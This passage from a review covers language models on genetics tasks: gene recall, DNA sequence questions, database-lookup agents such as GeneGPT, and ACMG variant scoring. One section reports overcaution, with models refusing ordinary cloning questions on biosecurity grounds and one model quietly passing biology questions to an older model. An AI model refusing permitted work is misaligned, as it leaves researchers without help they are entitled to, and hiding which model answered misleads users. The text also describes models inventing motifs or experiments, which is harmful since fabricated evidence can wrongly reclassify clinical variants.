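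Models do better when the answer is common scientific knowledge. In *Federated knowledge retrieval elevates large language model performance on biomedical benchmarks*, GPT-4o scored 56% on GeneTuring's gene–disease questions without retrieval, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 33%. Papers about a disease usually name the genes linked to it, and the larger model had apparently retained more of these associations.

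*Benchmarking the performance of large language models on medical genetics questions* covers more recent models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5), but a model can partly reason through its questions, which are on subjects such as recognising syndromes. All three models still missed a question about the genes involved in pancreatic cancer.

GPT-4o's 99% error rate is not a reliable estimate for current models, because larger models retain more and may now recall some of the identifiers that GPT-4o missed. But the reasons for the failures remain. Ensembl numbers are still arbitrary, and models still have nothing to learn from when nobody has written about a variant.

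### Little-studied genes and empty records

If recall depends on how often a fact appears in text, models should do worse on genes that few people study. Huang, Long and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SciHorizon-Gene* with questions generated from public databases. Their full set has more than 540,000 questions on over 190,000 human genes. They gave 27 models a sample of 2,710 questions, and repeated the multiple-choice ones with the right option in each position, because models tend to favour some positions.

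For little-studied genes, the test used symbols that begin with "LOC", which mark predicted genes that have no standard symbol yet. GPT-5 picked the right full name for 36.2% of LOC genes and 99.2% of other genes. Its published average for full names, 67.7%, therefore overstates its accuracy on LOC genes and understates it on the others.

The full-name test probably exaggerates the gap in knowledge between LOC genes and other genes, since an ordinary symbol often abbreviates the gene's name and a model can match the letters. Matching letters doesn't help with chromosome questions, on which GPT-5 scored 68.8% for other genes and 36.2% for LOC genes.

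Some questions had no answer in the database, and for these the correct choice was "no right answer". Huang and colleagues counted any other choice as a hallucination.

| Model | Chromosome, LOC genes | Chromosome, other genes | Chose "no right answer" correctly, synonyms | Chose "no right answer" correctly, chromosome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.8% | 42.0% | 88.3% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5 | 36.2% | 68.8% | 82.4% | 55.6% |
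| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.2% | 68.9% | 85.6% | 50.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26.2% | 64.5% | 64.3% | 23.7% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 14.9% | 28.7% | 4.2% | 0.1% |

Huang and colleagues report that larger and newer models tend to hallucinate less, but their results show the opposite for newer models in two well-known families. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o on both kinds of unanswerable question, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A newer model is therefore not necessarily safer for a question that may have no answer.

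A high score on the unanswerable questions doesn't prove good judgement either, because a model that always chose "no right answer" would get 100%. GPT-4o did far better than GPT-5 at recognising a missing chromosome location but far worse at naming the chromosome of an ordinary gene. If both tests included "no right answer" as an option, GPT-4o may simply have chosen it more often. The reference answers are also imperfect, because an empty database field shows only that curators have recorded nothing. A model that gave a real synonym missing from the database would be counted as hallucinating.

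### Incomplete answers

Many questions about genes have several right answers. Huang and colleagues scored responses to these questions on precision, the share of the model's choices that are correct, and recall, the share of the correct answers that the model chose. If a gene has four synonyms and a model picks two of them and nothing else, its precision is 100% and its recall is 50%. The F1 score combines the two as twice their product divided by their sum, which is 67% in this example.

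Precision was almost always higher than recall, meaning the models omitted correct items more often than they included false ones. GPT-5 scored 85.5% on synonyms and 82.4% on related proteins, but 55.0% on expression patterns, which describe the tissues where a gene is active. Omissions are harder to notice than false items, because checking each item on a list doesn't reveal what is missing. Someone who asks a model for a gene's aliases and searches the literature with an incomplete list will miss papers that use only the omitted names.

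Training on biomedical text did not solve the problem. MedGemma-27B, a medical version of Google's Gemma, averaged 41.3% across all question types, compared with 47.8% for the general Gemma 3 model of the same size. BioMistral-7B scored about the same as the general Mistral-7B. Huang and colleagues suggest that papers and clinical notes contain few of the structured details these questions require. BioGPT and BioMedLM, also trained on biomedical text, were among the weakest models on GeneTuring.

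Giving the models abstracts of papers about a gene did not reliably help either. One task was to list the gene's functions in the official terms of the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary. With abstracts, GPT-5's score fell from 50.0% to 36.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 47.7% to 21.5%, while GPT-4 Turbo's rose from 26.6% to 37.3%. The models seem to have used phrases from the abstracts instead of the official terms.

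Part of the decline may be due to wording, because the graders' software counts any term that it can't match to the vocabulary as a hallucination, even if the term describes a real function. Similarly, when GPT-4o was given abstracts, its free-text summary of the gene SHOC2 grew from 51 to 137 words and added details that the abstracts supported, but it scored lower because it resembled the short reference text less.

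### Reading raw DNA

When a question includes the sequence, a model doesn't have to recall the letters, but it still has to recognise what they mean. Long and colleagues tested this with 5,200 questions on sequences of 6 to 1,000 letters. They used six models from 2025, which were Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-Max, GPT-5.1, Llama 4 and Grok 4.1. Guessing gets 50% of the two-option questions right and 25% of the four-option ones.

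For comparison, the researchers trained much simpler programs on the same tasks. One only counts how often each three-letter combination occurs in the sequence.

| Task | Best of six models, two options | Three-letter counts, two options | Best of six models, four options | Three-letter counts, four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell promoters from enhancers (switches that control genes) | 70.6% | 81.8% | 66.0% | 69.4% |
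| Find splice sites (where cells cut and rejoin RNA) | 54.4% | 55.0% | 33.4% | 28.2% |
| Sort sequences into viruses, prokaryotes (such as bacteria) and eukaryotes (such as animals) | 78.8% | 94.8% | 77.0% | 91.0% |
| Predict histone marks (chemical tags on DNA's packaging) | 57.2% | 56.6% | 37.8% | 35.6% |
| Find where a given protein binds in 100 letters | 59.8% | 58.6% | 59.0% | 51.2% |
| Recognise a protein's short binding pattern (motif) | 84.0% | 70.0% | 92.0% | 57.0% |

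Gemini 3 Pro was the best model overall, averaging 66.3% on two-option questions and 60.9% on four-option ones. The counting program averaged 69.5% on two-option questions, above every model, and 55.4% on four-option questions, below Gemini. The program had an advantage because it learned from labelled examples, while the models had only general instructions. Still, its results show that the sequences contained simple clues that the models did not use.

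The models did best on motif questions, where the clue is a short run of letters. On the four-option questions, all six beat both the counting program and DNABERT-2, a specialised DNA model that was far ahead on most other tasks. Motifs for well-known proteins appear in many papers, so the answers may again have been in the training text. The exact scores are uncertain because there were only 100 motif questions in each format. Splice sites were much harder. The best two-option score, 54.4% on 500 questions, is barely distinguishable from guessing.

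Accuracy fell even more when questions required an extra step of inference. CTCF is a protein that binds DNA and helps to fold it into loops. Long and colleagues asked about the same sequences in two ways, once naming CTCF and once asking only about the loops and boundaries it helps to form. To answer the second version, a model has to identify CTCF as the relevant protein and then look for its motif. On four-option questions, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 63.9% to 27.1%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 67.5% to 44.6%. People who don't know the protein's name will tend to ask the second kind of question.

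Letting GPT-5.1 reason at length before it answered raised its average from 44.0% to 52.3% on four-option questions, but only from 58.0% to 60.8% on two-option questions.

Long and colleagues also examined 200 of Gemini 3 Pro's errors. In 47% the model relied too much on a familiar pattern, and in 32% it relied too much on the overall mix of letters. For example, it mistook a virus for a prokaryote because the sequence was rich in G and C. In another 8% it treated sequences that the researchers had deliberately shuffled as meaningful.

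In the remaining 13% of cases, the model got the letters themselves wrong. In one, it supported its answer by quoting a motif that was not in the sequence it had received. *Genolator enables protein function interpretation using a multimodal large language model* describes a related problem in GPT-4.1, which falsely recalled genomic data when given the sequences of well-known genes such as BRCA1 and the insulin gene. A quoted motif makes an answer look well supported, but a text search of the input will show whether the motif is there.

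## Answers looked up in databases

If a model can't produce a variant's location from its training, it can look it up in a database. To do so, it has to choose the right database, write a valid request, find the right record in the reply and copy the right field. GeneGPT, which Jin and colleagues built in 2023, is convenient for studying these steps because each one produces text that can be read.

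### One lookup, step by step

GeneGPT ran on Codex, an OpenAI language model trained on computer code, with no extra training for this job. Each new question came at the end of a long prompt that contained an instruction, descriptions of two NCBI web services and four worked examples, and Codex continued the pattern of the examples. Each example had a question, then one or more web addresses in square brackets, each followed by an arrow and NCBI's reply, and finally the answer.

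One test question asked for the chromosome locations of the genes related to cleft palate with ankyloglossia (tongue-tie). The prompt told Codex to split the question into smaller ones, and the lookup went like this:

1. Codex wrote its first sub-question, which asked for the disease's number in OMIM, a catalogue of human genes and genetic diseases. It then wrote a web address that searches OMIM for the disease name, followed by an arrow.
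2. At the arrow, the surrounding program stopped the text generation, called the address and pasted NCBI's raw reply into the text.
3. Codex continued from there and read out the number, 303400.
4. A second call, using that number, gave Codex the gene symbol CPX.
5. Codex searched NCBI's gene database for CPX and got twenty record numbers. It copied all twenty into a fourth address, which requested a summary of each record.
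6. Codex read the summaries and answered "Xq21.1", a band on the X chromosome.

The answer was correct, but the last two steps could easily have gone wrong. The search named no species and asked for at most twenty records, so it may have missed other matches. Record 50945 is TBX22, the gene that causes this kind of cleft palate. Record 1371 is CPOX, a human gene on chromosome 3 that also has CPX as an alias. If Codex had given the location of CPOX instead, only someone who knew the disease would have noticed the mistake.

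### What the database added

Jin and colleagues tested GeneGPT on nine tasks, each with 50 questions, from an early version of the GeneTuring benchmark. The table gives scores from 0 to 1 for the version of GeneGPT that did best overall, which had only two worked examples in its prompt. New Bing was Microsoft's search chatbot in early 2023.

| Task | ChatGPT | New Bing | GeneGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
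| Official symbol for an alias | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Symbol for an Ensembl number | 0.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Gene linked to a variant | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Chromosome of a variant | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Location of a gene | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Genes linked to a disease | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Whether a gene codes for a protein | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Position of a human DNA sequence | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
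| Species of a DNA sequence | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| Average | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.83 |

GeneGPT was almost perfect when the question contained an rsID or an Ensembl number. Each of these identifiers leads to a single record, so a correct request leaves little doubt about which record to use. Searching by gene or disease name is harder, although names are easier for people to use, because several records can match the same name.

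New Bing did better than GeneGPT at linking diseases to genes. Many web pages discuss these links. Of GeneGPT's 20 errors on this task, 15 came from choosing the wrong database or not using one, typically searching the gene database instead of OMIM. Neither of the two worked examples in this version's prompt used OMIM. A longer prompt with an OMIM example raised GeneGPT's score on this task to 0.76 but lowered its overall average to 0.80.

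The score of 0.44 on human sequences understates how often GeneGPT found the right chromosome. The questions did not specify a genome build, so Jin and colleagues gave half a point for the right chromosome with the wrong position. Their error counts fit one fully correct answer, 42 half-correct ones and seven failures, which would mean GeneGPT found the right chromosome 43 times out of 50.

That makes 86%, which is the fairer figure to compare with Shang and colleagues' SeqSnap, because SeqSnap had to name only the chromosome. SeqSnap got 92% of the human sequences right and 85% of the sequences from several species. The second result is close to GeneGPT's 0.88, though the two systems answered different sets of questions.

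### Questions that need several lookups

The cleft palate question comes from GeneHop, a set of 150 questions that Jin and colleagues wrote to test chains of lookups. GeneGPT averaged 0.50 on it and New Bing 0.24. GeneGPT scored 0.67 on finding the locations of a disease's genes, 0.55 on finding the function of the gene linked to a variant, and only 0.28 on finding the aliases of the gene that contains a given sequence.

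Some answers that counted as correct were not very useful. When asked for the function of the gene linked to rs1241371358, GeneGPT found the gene LRRC23 and answered "Predicted to be active in cytosol". The cytosol is the fluid inside a cell, so the answer gives a location rather than a function. The graders accepted it because it matched the database summary.

Jin and colleagues read through GeneGPT's errors by hand. These are the totals for each type, counting partly correct answers as errors:

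| What went wrong | GeneTuring | GeneHop |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong database, or no database call | 15 | 4 |
| Right database, wrong search terms or settings | 1 | 37 |
| Reply contained the answer, but the model did not extract it | 10 | 38 |
| Right call, but the reply did not contain the answer | 27 | 5 |
| Other, mostly sequence matching and genome builds | 48 | 1 |

The model caused almost all of the errors on chains of lookups, but clearly caused only about a quarter of those on single lookups. Of the 38 errors on the sequence and alias task, 30 came from badly written requests. All 29 errors on gene function occurred because the model failed to extract an answer that was in the reply. Early mistakes also carry through a chain, because each later request contains the previous answer. If every step succeeds 90% of the time, a chain of four succeeds about 66% of the time.

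Jin and colleagues concluded that NCBI's reply did not contain the answer for 17 of the 50 gene locations. Chen, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2025), in *Beyond GeneGPT*, rebuilt the system with different models and also attributed 17 gene location errors to missing information. The cause could be a gap in the database, or it could be that both systems searched in much the same way.

### Replacing the model behind the system

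OpenAI has retired the models that GeneGPT used, so nobody can repeat the original experiment. In *From Single to Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Abedini, Shami and Silvello (2026) tried to reproduce two later variants of GeneGPT with a newer OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini. The first, "turbo", kept the arrow mechanism and had originally used GPT-3.5. The second, "lang", used a standard software framework that alternates between reasoning and tool calls.

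| Task | Turbo, original | Turbo, repeated | Lang, original | Lang, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol for an Ensembl number | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| Chromosome of a variant | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Whether a gene codes for a protein | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Position of a human DNA sequence | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| Species of a DNA sequence | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

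GPT-4o-mini did not write its requests in the format that the turbo program required, so the program did not recognise them and looped without producing a result. This explains most of the fall from 0.42 to 0.07 on human sequences and has little to do with the model's knowledge of DNA. The lang version improved with the same model, although Abedini and colleagues had to guess at parts of its design because the original paper did not describe them.

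Chen and colleagues found something similar with openly available models. Given GeneGPT's prompt and the first ten questions of each task, Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters averaged 0.89, slightly better than the original system, while Llama 3.1 with 70 billion averaged 0.19. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size.) A version of Qwen2.5 specialised in programming averaged 0.32; it could write the web addresses but was bad at finding the answer in the reply.

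Small changes to the prompt also mattered. When Chen and colleagues removed the documentation and two of the four worked examples, the score of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model hardly changed, but that of the 32-billion-parameter model fell from 0.838 to 0.467. On Ensembl numbers, the smaller model went from getting every question right to getting none right. A hospital or laboratory that replaces the model in a working lookup tool should therefore test the tool again, even if the new model is generally better.

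### Dividing the work, or taking it away from the model

Abedini and colleagues then built their own system, GenomAgent, which divides the work among several model-driven components. One identifies the type of question, and another queries NCBI, HGNC and the University of California, Santa Cruz, genome browser in parallel. If a database returns a web page, another component writes a short program to extract the relevant part. A final component compares the sources and writes the answer.

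GenomAgent averaged 0.93 on the nine GeneTuring tasks, compared with 0.83 for GeneGPT, and the whole test cost $2.11, compared with $10.06 for GeneGPT. It scored 0.98 on gene names and averaged 0.98 on the three location tasks. To average that much, it must have got nearly all the gene locations right, including ones that GeneGPT could not find in NCBI's replies. The most plausible reason is that GenomAgent uses more databases.

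The improvement on sequence alignment, from 0.66 to 0.85, is harder to interpret because Abedini and colleagues gave more partial credit for positions that were nearly right. They write that they applied the new scoring to both systems, yet their GeneGPT scores are identical to those published under the old scoring. They also did not test the components separately, so nobody knows which of them helped.

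Chen and colleagues' system, OpenBioLLM, divides the work in a similar way and scored up to 0.849 on GeneTuring and 0.830 on GeneHop. In its database component, the model supplies only the search terms and choices, and ordinary code builds the web address with fixed settings, such as sorting results by relevance.

Hong and Trejo Banos (2025) took this much further in *Nano Bio-Agents (NBA)*. In their system, a language model identifies the type of question and picks out the gene, sequence or disease. Prewritten code then queries the databases, and a model reads the result. They tested the system with 50 models and found that size mattered surprisingly little above about three billion parameters. Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters scored 93%, whereas Chen and colleagues had found that the same model could not handle GeneGPT's prompt at all. Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller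 models, scored highest at 98%.

The 98% is not directly comparable with GeneGPT's 0.83, because Hong and Trejo Banos corrected the benchmark first. They updated old answers, excluded the 2% of questions that they could not reconcile with the databases, and specified a genome build for the sequence questions, which removed the half-point ceiling. When they tested models without tools, they also had to forbid web searches, because the benchmark's questions and answers are on public websites and a chatbot with web access can score well by finding the answers there.

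They also wrote a version that answers these nine types of question without a generative model. It compares the wording of a question with stored questions to identify its type, then runs the matching database query. This is probably the best option for a laboratory that asks the same few kinds of question every day, because a language model would add only tolerance for different phrasing. However, somebody has to write a new procedure for every new kind of question.

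### Unfamiliar databases

Researchers use far more databases than GeneTuring covers. Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) tested how well models deal with this variety in *LABBench2*, a benchmark of more than 1,900 biology research tasks. They chose the databases by using a language model to find where 1,000 recent papers had obtained or deposited their data, and by adding suggestions from scientists. The resulting test, DbQA2, has 86 questions on 43 sources, an average of two per source. It is hardly possible to prepare a fixed procedure for each kind of question, so the model has to work out how each database is organised.

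Laurent and colleagues gave the models web search and the ability to run code. These tools helped a lot with finding facts in papers, patents and clinical trial records, but DbQA2 remained one of the hardest parts of the benchmark. On Edison Scientific's public leaderboard, *LABBench2*, the best score in August 2026 was 93.3% on clinical trials, 90.9% on patents and 85.1% on research papers, but 45.3% on DbQA2. Trial records and patents are mostly prose, which a search engine can index and a model can read, whereas a database entry may be reachable only through a form or a specialised query, among many entries with similar names.

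The leaderboard is already behind. Its newest models are GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and companies have since published much higher LABBench2 figures for later models. These figures cover different things:

| Score | What it covers | Model | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45.3% | DbQA2 only | Gemini 3 Pro | Edison Scientific |
| 44.2% | SeqQA2 (sequence work) only | Claude Opus 4.6 | Edison Scientific |
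| 60.9% | Average of 14 of the 15 parts | GPT-5.2 with tools | Edison Scientific |
| 82.1% | One figure for LABBench2 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google DeepMind |

The last figure comes from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, which reports three other results in the same row, ranging from 76.1% to 81.2%. It cannot be compared with the 45% for databases. DbQA2 makes up only 4.5% of the benchmark's questions, so if all questions count equally, a model could get every DbQA2 question wrong and still score 95% overall.

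Even so, newer models have very likely improved at database access. A model that matched the best August score on each of the 15 parts would average only 67%. To average 82%, a model must do much better on at least some of the weak parts, and DbQA2 and SeqQA2 are two of the weakest. A limited search found no separate DbQA2 or SeqQA2 score for any model newer than those on the leaderboard, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

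### Sequences the model has to fetch

SeqQA2, the sequence part of LABBench2, has 400 questions of 20 types, including primer design and the share of G and C letters in a sequence. A program checks the answers. For primers, it simulates the copying reaction to see whether the model's design would produce the right piece of DNA, so it can accept any of the many designs that would work.

Many of the questions come in three forms: the sequence is in the prompt, in an attached file, or left for the model to retrieve from a database. Models did about equally well with the prompt and the file if they could open the file type. Laurent and colleagues describe performance as "very poor" in all cases when models had to retrieve the sequence themselves, even with tools. The same was true of the benchmark's cloning questions, which ask for a complete plan for assembling a piece of DNA.

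Tools raised scores on the sequence questions and reduced the differences between models, probably because the models ran code instead of processing the letters themselves. But the models did worst on tasks that involve finding or changing a short stretch within a longer sequence, such as primer design. A researcher who asks for primers by gene name is therefore asking a model to retrieve a sequence and design primers for it, and the tested models did both badly. Pasting in a sequence from a trusted record at least avoids the retrieval problem, and it specifies which transcript and version the primers are for.

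The leaderboard's 44.2% for SeqQA2 probably understates what models can do when given the sequence. In June 2026, Edison Scientific listed a different leader, Gemini 3 Pro, at 52.5%. In August the number of test runs was the same, but the column was now labeled "mean score". Most likely, the board used to show each model's best result and now shows an average that includes the retrieval questions.

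### Refusals on safety grounds

AI companies restrict some answers about biology because they could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, but these restrictions can also block ordinary laboratory questions. In the UK AI Security Institute's rerun of *LABBench2*, GPT-5.2 declined about 40% of the 14 cloning questions on biosecurity grounds, which partly explains its low score on those questions. These refusals don't show a lack of skill, but they still leave a researcher without the cloning plan they need.

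A refusal is harder to notice when the company passes the question to another model. At its launch in June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 switched to the older Opus 4.8 for most tasks that even mentioned biology, R&D World reported. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, shows how much this can affect a test. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 55.56% when the testers counted its refusals as failures and 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered those questions instead, so more than a third of the higher score came from the older model.

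Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, describes safeguards that stop the model from doing certain tasks in high-risk areas of biology. A question about an inherited variant should not fall into that category, but anyone who chooses a tool for its benchmark score should check which model actually answers questions about genes.

### Failures that leave no error message

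A program that makes every call successfully and still gives a wrong answer has failed more seriously than one stuck in a loop. The loop is annoying but harmless, because nobody mistakes it for an answer.

The most common cause of errors is probably a search that matches several records. Chen and colleagues describe a question about the official symbol of TFA, which is the official symbol in one record and an alias in another. The correct answer was in the record that lists TFA as an alias, but NCBI ranked the other record higher, and the model used that one. On another question, about the chromosome of the gene RGS16, the model did not request results sorted by relevance, and the few records returned did not include the right one.

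Some of these errors are debatable. When asked for the official symbol of GalNAc-T4, the model answered GALNT4. The benchmark marked this wrong because its answer key has POC1B-GALNT4, whose listed aliases include GalNAc-T4 with exactly that capitalisation. GALNT4 is also an official symbol, and many geneticists would have given the same answer.

Searches can return records from the wrong species in the same way. Neither the CPX search nor the worked example in GeneGPT's prompt was restricted to human genes, which is why mouse records appeared in the results for LMP10. Restricting every search to human genes would remove this risk and is easy to do in code. A model that has to add the restriction itself each time will sometimes leave it out.

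A wrong genome build is harder to spot. When Chen and colleagues sent human sequences to NCBI's matching program, the model usually named the right chromosome, but the position often came from GRCh37 or from a separately sequenced fragment, while the answer key used GRCh38. An example in Hong and Trejo Banos's paper suggests how a position from the wrong build could affect later analysis. Their system looked up rs7903146 and used AlphaGenome, a Google DeepMind model that predicts the effects of DNA changes, to see whether the variant affects splicing. The paper places the variant at position 114,758,349 on chromosome 10 without naming a build. That is the GRCh37 position. In GRCh38, which AlphaGenome uses, the variant is at 112,998,590. The description doesn't make clear which position the system used. If it used the printed one, the predicted 50% drop in the use of a splice site is about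 a different piece of DNA.

Transcripts can cause the same problem. None of the nine GeneTuring tasks requires models to give a position in a transcript, so the scores above don't measure how often models pick the wrong transcript.

A database can also return nothing. GeneGPT then pastes the empty reply into the text and Codex continues writing. Nothing in the design stops it from answering from memory, and a user would reasonably assume that the answer came from NCBI because the tool is connected to it. Jin and colleagues counted 32 cases in which the call was right but the reply lacked the answer. The counts do not show how many of these led to a guess. Newer models may be better at reporting that a search found nothing, but Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) still lists hallucinations among the model's known limitations.

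Long database replies cause a related problem. The original GeneGPT software cut text to fit the model's input limit, and Abedini and colleagues found that this removed information needed for the answer. Nothing in a shortened record shows the model that text is missing. Removing the limit solves this, but they also found that the model lost track of the question when a reply was very long.

Better models sometimes give worse answers because they stop searching too soon. When Chen and colleagues replaced the 14-billion-parameter model in OpenBioLLM's database component with a 32-billion-parameter one, the score for locating disease genes fell from 0.79 to 0.69. The smaller model looked up the disease, then its genes, then the location of each gene. The larger one often tried to get all of this from the disease summary, which was quicker but gave incomplete or inaccurate results.

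Finally, the record may be out of date, or the question may contain an identifier that no longer works. Hong and Trejo Banos found both problems in GeneTuring. One question used an Ensembl number that does not exist in the current human database, and the accepted answers for the alias PTH1 had to be extended to include PTRH1. Their system also stores replies to avoid repeating queries. This saves time, but if nobody clears them, the tool will keep giving the old answer after NCBI has corrected it.

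## Answers that classify a variant

A language model can retrieve a variant's record correctly and still be wrong about what the variant does. Laboratories follow written rules to weigh the evidence and assign a variant to one of five classes, so researchers can see where a model departs from the experts.

### The 28 criteria

The 2015 standard by Richards and colleagues has 28 criteria, 16 for evidence that a variant causes disease and 12 for evidence that it doesn't. Each has a short code. In PS3, for example, P means pathogenic, S means strong, and 3 is a serial number.

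| Strength of pathogenic evidence | Criteria | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Very strong | 1 | PVS1: the variant should eliminate the gene's product, and losing that product causes the disease |
| Strong | 4 | PS3: a well-established laboratory experiment shows damage to the gene or protein |
| Moderate | 6 | PM2: the variant is absent from databases of the general population |
| Supporting | 5 | PP3: several prediction programs rate the variant as damaging |

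Most benign criteria are strong or supporting. For example, BS1 applies when a variant is too common to cause the disease in question. BA1 alone is enough to classify a variant as benign. It applies when more than 5% of gene copies in a population database carry the variant.

The standard gives prediction programs little weight because most were only 65–80% accurate on known disease variants when Richards and colleagues wrote it. The programs also share much of their input data, so a laboratory may count their combined results as only one piece of evidence, however many agree.

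Many of the criteria require knowledge of the gene. A new variant that cuts short the protein made from CFTR, the cystic fibrosis gene, would probably count as pathogenic. The same kind of variant in the heart gene MYH7 would not meet PVS1 for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, because that disease comes from altered MYH7 protein, not missing protein. ClinGen therefore convenes expert panels that adapt the criteria to particular genes and diseases. Laner (2026), in a talk on variant interpretation, recommends a panel's version over the general one.

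Two of the original criteria, PP5 and BP6, let a laboratory count another reputable source's classification as evidence even if it couldn't see the data behind it. Farris (2026), in *Clinical Variant Interpretation*, lists BP6 as discontinued. An AI tool that treats a ClinVar classification as evidence does much the same thing as a laboratory applying these criteria. If the tool also cites the studies behind that classification, it counts them twice.

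### From criteria to a probability

Richards and colleagues considered giving each criterion points, which most people at their 2013 workshop favoured. They instead wrote rules for combining criteria, because points would imply a more exact understanding of the evidence than anyone had. For example, one strong and one moderate criterion make a variant "likely pathogenic".

Tavtigian, Greenblatt and colleagues found in *Modeling the ACMG/AMP Variant Classification Guidelines as a Bayesian Classification Framework* that the rules are close to Bayes' rule, a standard calculation in probability that the 2015 committee had not considered. Bayes' rule starts with a prior, the probability that a variant is pathogenic before anyone looks at the evidence. Each piece of evidence then multiplies the odds by some factor.

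The rules fitted best when the factor for each strength of evidence was the square of the factor for the strength below it, so that two supporting criteria equal one moderate criterion. Tavtigian and colleagues illustrated this with a factor of 350 for very strong evidence, meaning that it multiplies the odds that a variant is pathogenic by 350. The factor for strong evidence is then the square root of 350, about 18.7, and the factors for moderate and supporting evidence are 4.33 and 2.08. Benign evidence divides the odds by the same amounts. Tavtigian and colleagues used a prior probability of 10%, which suits a test of several relevant genes that finds about ten variants, one of which is the cause.

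*Fitting a naturally scaled point system to the ACMG/AMP variant classification guidelines* (2020) converted these factors into points that a laboratory can add. As *Evaluating predictors of kinase activity of STK11 variants* sets out, supporting, moderate, strong and very strong evidence are worth 1, 2, 4 and 8 points, with a minus sign for benign evidence. The calculation is:

odds factor = 350^(points ÷ 8)

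probability = (0.1 × odds factor) ÷ (0.1 × odds factor + 0.9)

The cut-offs below are those in *Genetic determinants of testicular sperm extraction outcomes*, and the probabilities follow from the formula.

| Class | Points | Probability that the variant is pathogenic |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogenic | 10 or more | 99.4% or more |
| Likely pathogenic | 6 to 9 | 90% to 98.8% |
| Uncertain significance | 0 to 5 | 10% to 81% |
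| Likely benign | −1 to −6 | 5% to 0.14% |
| Benign | −7 or less | 0.07% or less |

Suppose a laboratory finds a variant that changes one amino acid. The variant is absent from population databases (PM2, two points), and several prediction programs rate it as damaging (PP3, one point). Three points multiply the odds by about 9, so the probability that the variant is pathogenic is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.9), or 50%, which makes it a variant of uncertain significance (VUS).

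The laboratory then asks an AI tool for more evidence, and the tool describes an experiment that nobody did. If the laboratory accepts it as a strong functional study (PS3), the total rises to seven points. The odds factor becomes about 168, and the probability becomes 16.8 ÷ (16.8 + 0.9), or 95%. The variant becomes "likely pathogenic", a class that doctors act on. The arithmetic is correct, so rechecking it would not expose the mistake.

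A real experiment can have the same effect if the tool overrates it. The experiment would bring the probability to 68% as supporting evidence and 81% as moderate evidence. The variant would stay uncertain in both cases, and only a "strong" rating would change its class. Double counting is also a risk, because the formula assumes each piece of evidence is independent. If the tool scored two papers about one experiment as two strong findings, the variant would reach 11 points and become "pathogenic".

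The fixed prior is also a limitation, as the 2020 paper acknowledges. Seven points give a variant a 95% probability of being pathogenic if its prior probability is 10%, but only 63% if its prior is 1%.

The points also don't reproduce the 2015 rules exactly. Of the 18 combinations of criteria that Tavtigian and colleagues tested, two came out in a different class. Two strong criteria make a variant "pathogenic" under the 2015 rules but only "likely pathogenic" under the points system, where they total eight points. One very strong and one moderate criterion make a variant "likely pathogenic" under the rules but "pathogenic" under the points system. When *Assessing Allele Frequency Information* applied points to 6,606 variants that expert panels had classified, 299 of them (4.5%) changed class, including 43 that moved from "pathogenic" to "uncertain". A model and a laboratory can therefore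 agree on all the evidence but report different classes if one uses points and the other uses the 2015 rules.

### The draft of version 4

Version 4.0 of the standard uses points from the start and adds flow diagrams that guide people through the evidence. It was still a draft in summer 2026. ClinGen's *All v4 Pilot Calculator UI News* (2026) records a 23 July change to how the pilot calculator counts splicing evidence. ClinGen's *ACMGv4 Variant Pathogenicity Profile*, which describes how computers should store the new classifications, warns that the format may change significantly.

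In *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*, Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues report a trial of the draft standards on 30 variants. An average of 26 participants classified each variant, all given the same supporting evidence. When "likely pathogenic" was counted as pathogenic and "likely benign" as benign, leaving uncertain as the only other class, agreement was above 90% for 28 of the 30 variants.

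The worst case was a deletion that should have scored seven points. Sixteen participants called it likely pathogenic and ten called it uncertain. In addition, 42.3% of participants disagreed with the rules' classification of two variants as likely benign based on a single minus point.

These figures are a useful comparison for AI tools because they show how much trained people agree when they don't have to search for the evidence. But the 30 variants are not a typical sample, because Biesecker and colleagues chose them to test particular parts of the draft.

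The draft also appears to move the line between "benign" and "likely benign". The expected class for one pilot variant with −4 points was benign, but the earlier cut-offs would make it likely benign. An AI tool that reports a class should therefore include the version of the rules it used.

### Finding the evidence in papers

A hard variant takes about 80 minutes to interpret by hand, according to Murugan's Baylor College of Medicine presentation, *Accelerating Variant Interpretation with Large Reasoning Models*. Software can already apply some criteria, such as those on population frequency and computer predictions. The slower ones require someone to read papers, find the variant in them and work out what the results mean for it. Most tests of language models focus on this reading.

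For *CGBENCH*, Queen, Zhang and Zou (2025) built a test from ClinGen's public record of expert decisions. They gave eight models from 2024 and 2025 a variant, a disease, the full text of a paper and the relevant panel's rules. In one task, the model had five tries to choose the criterion that the paper supported.

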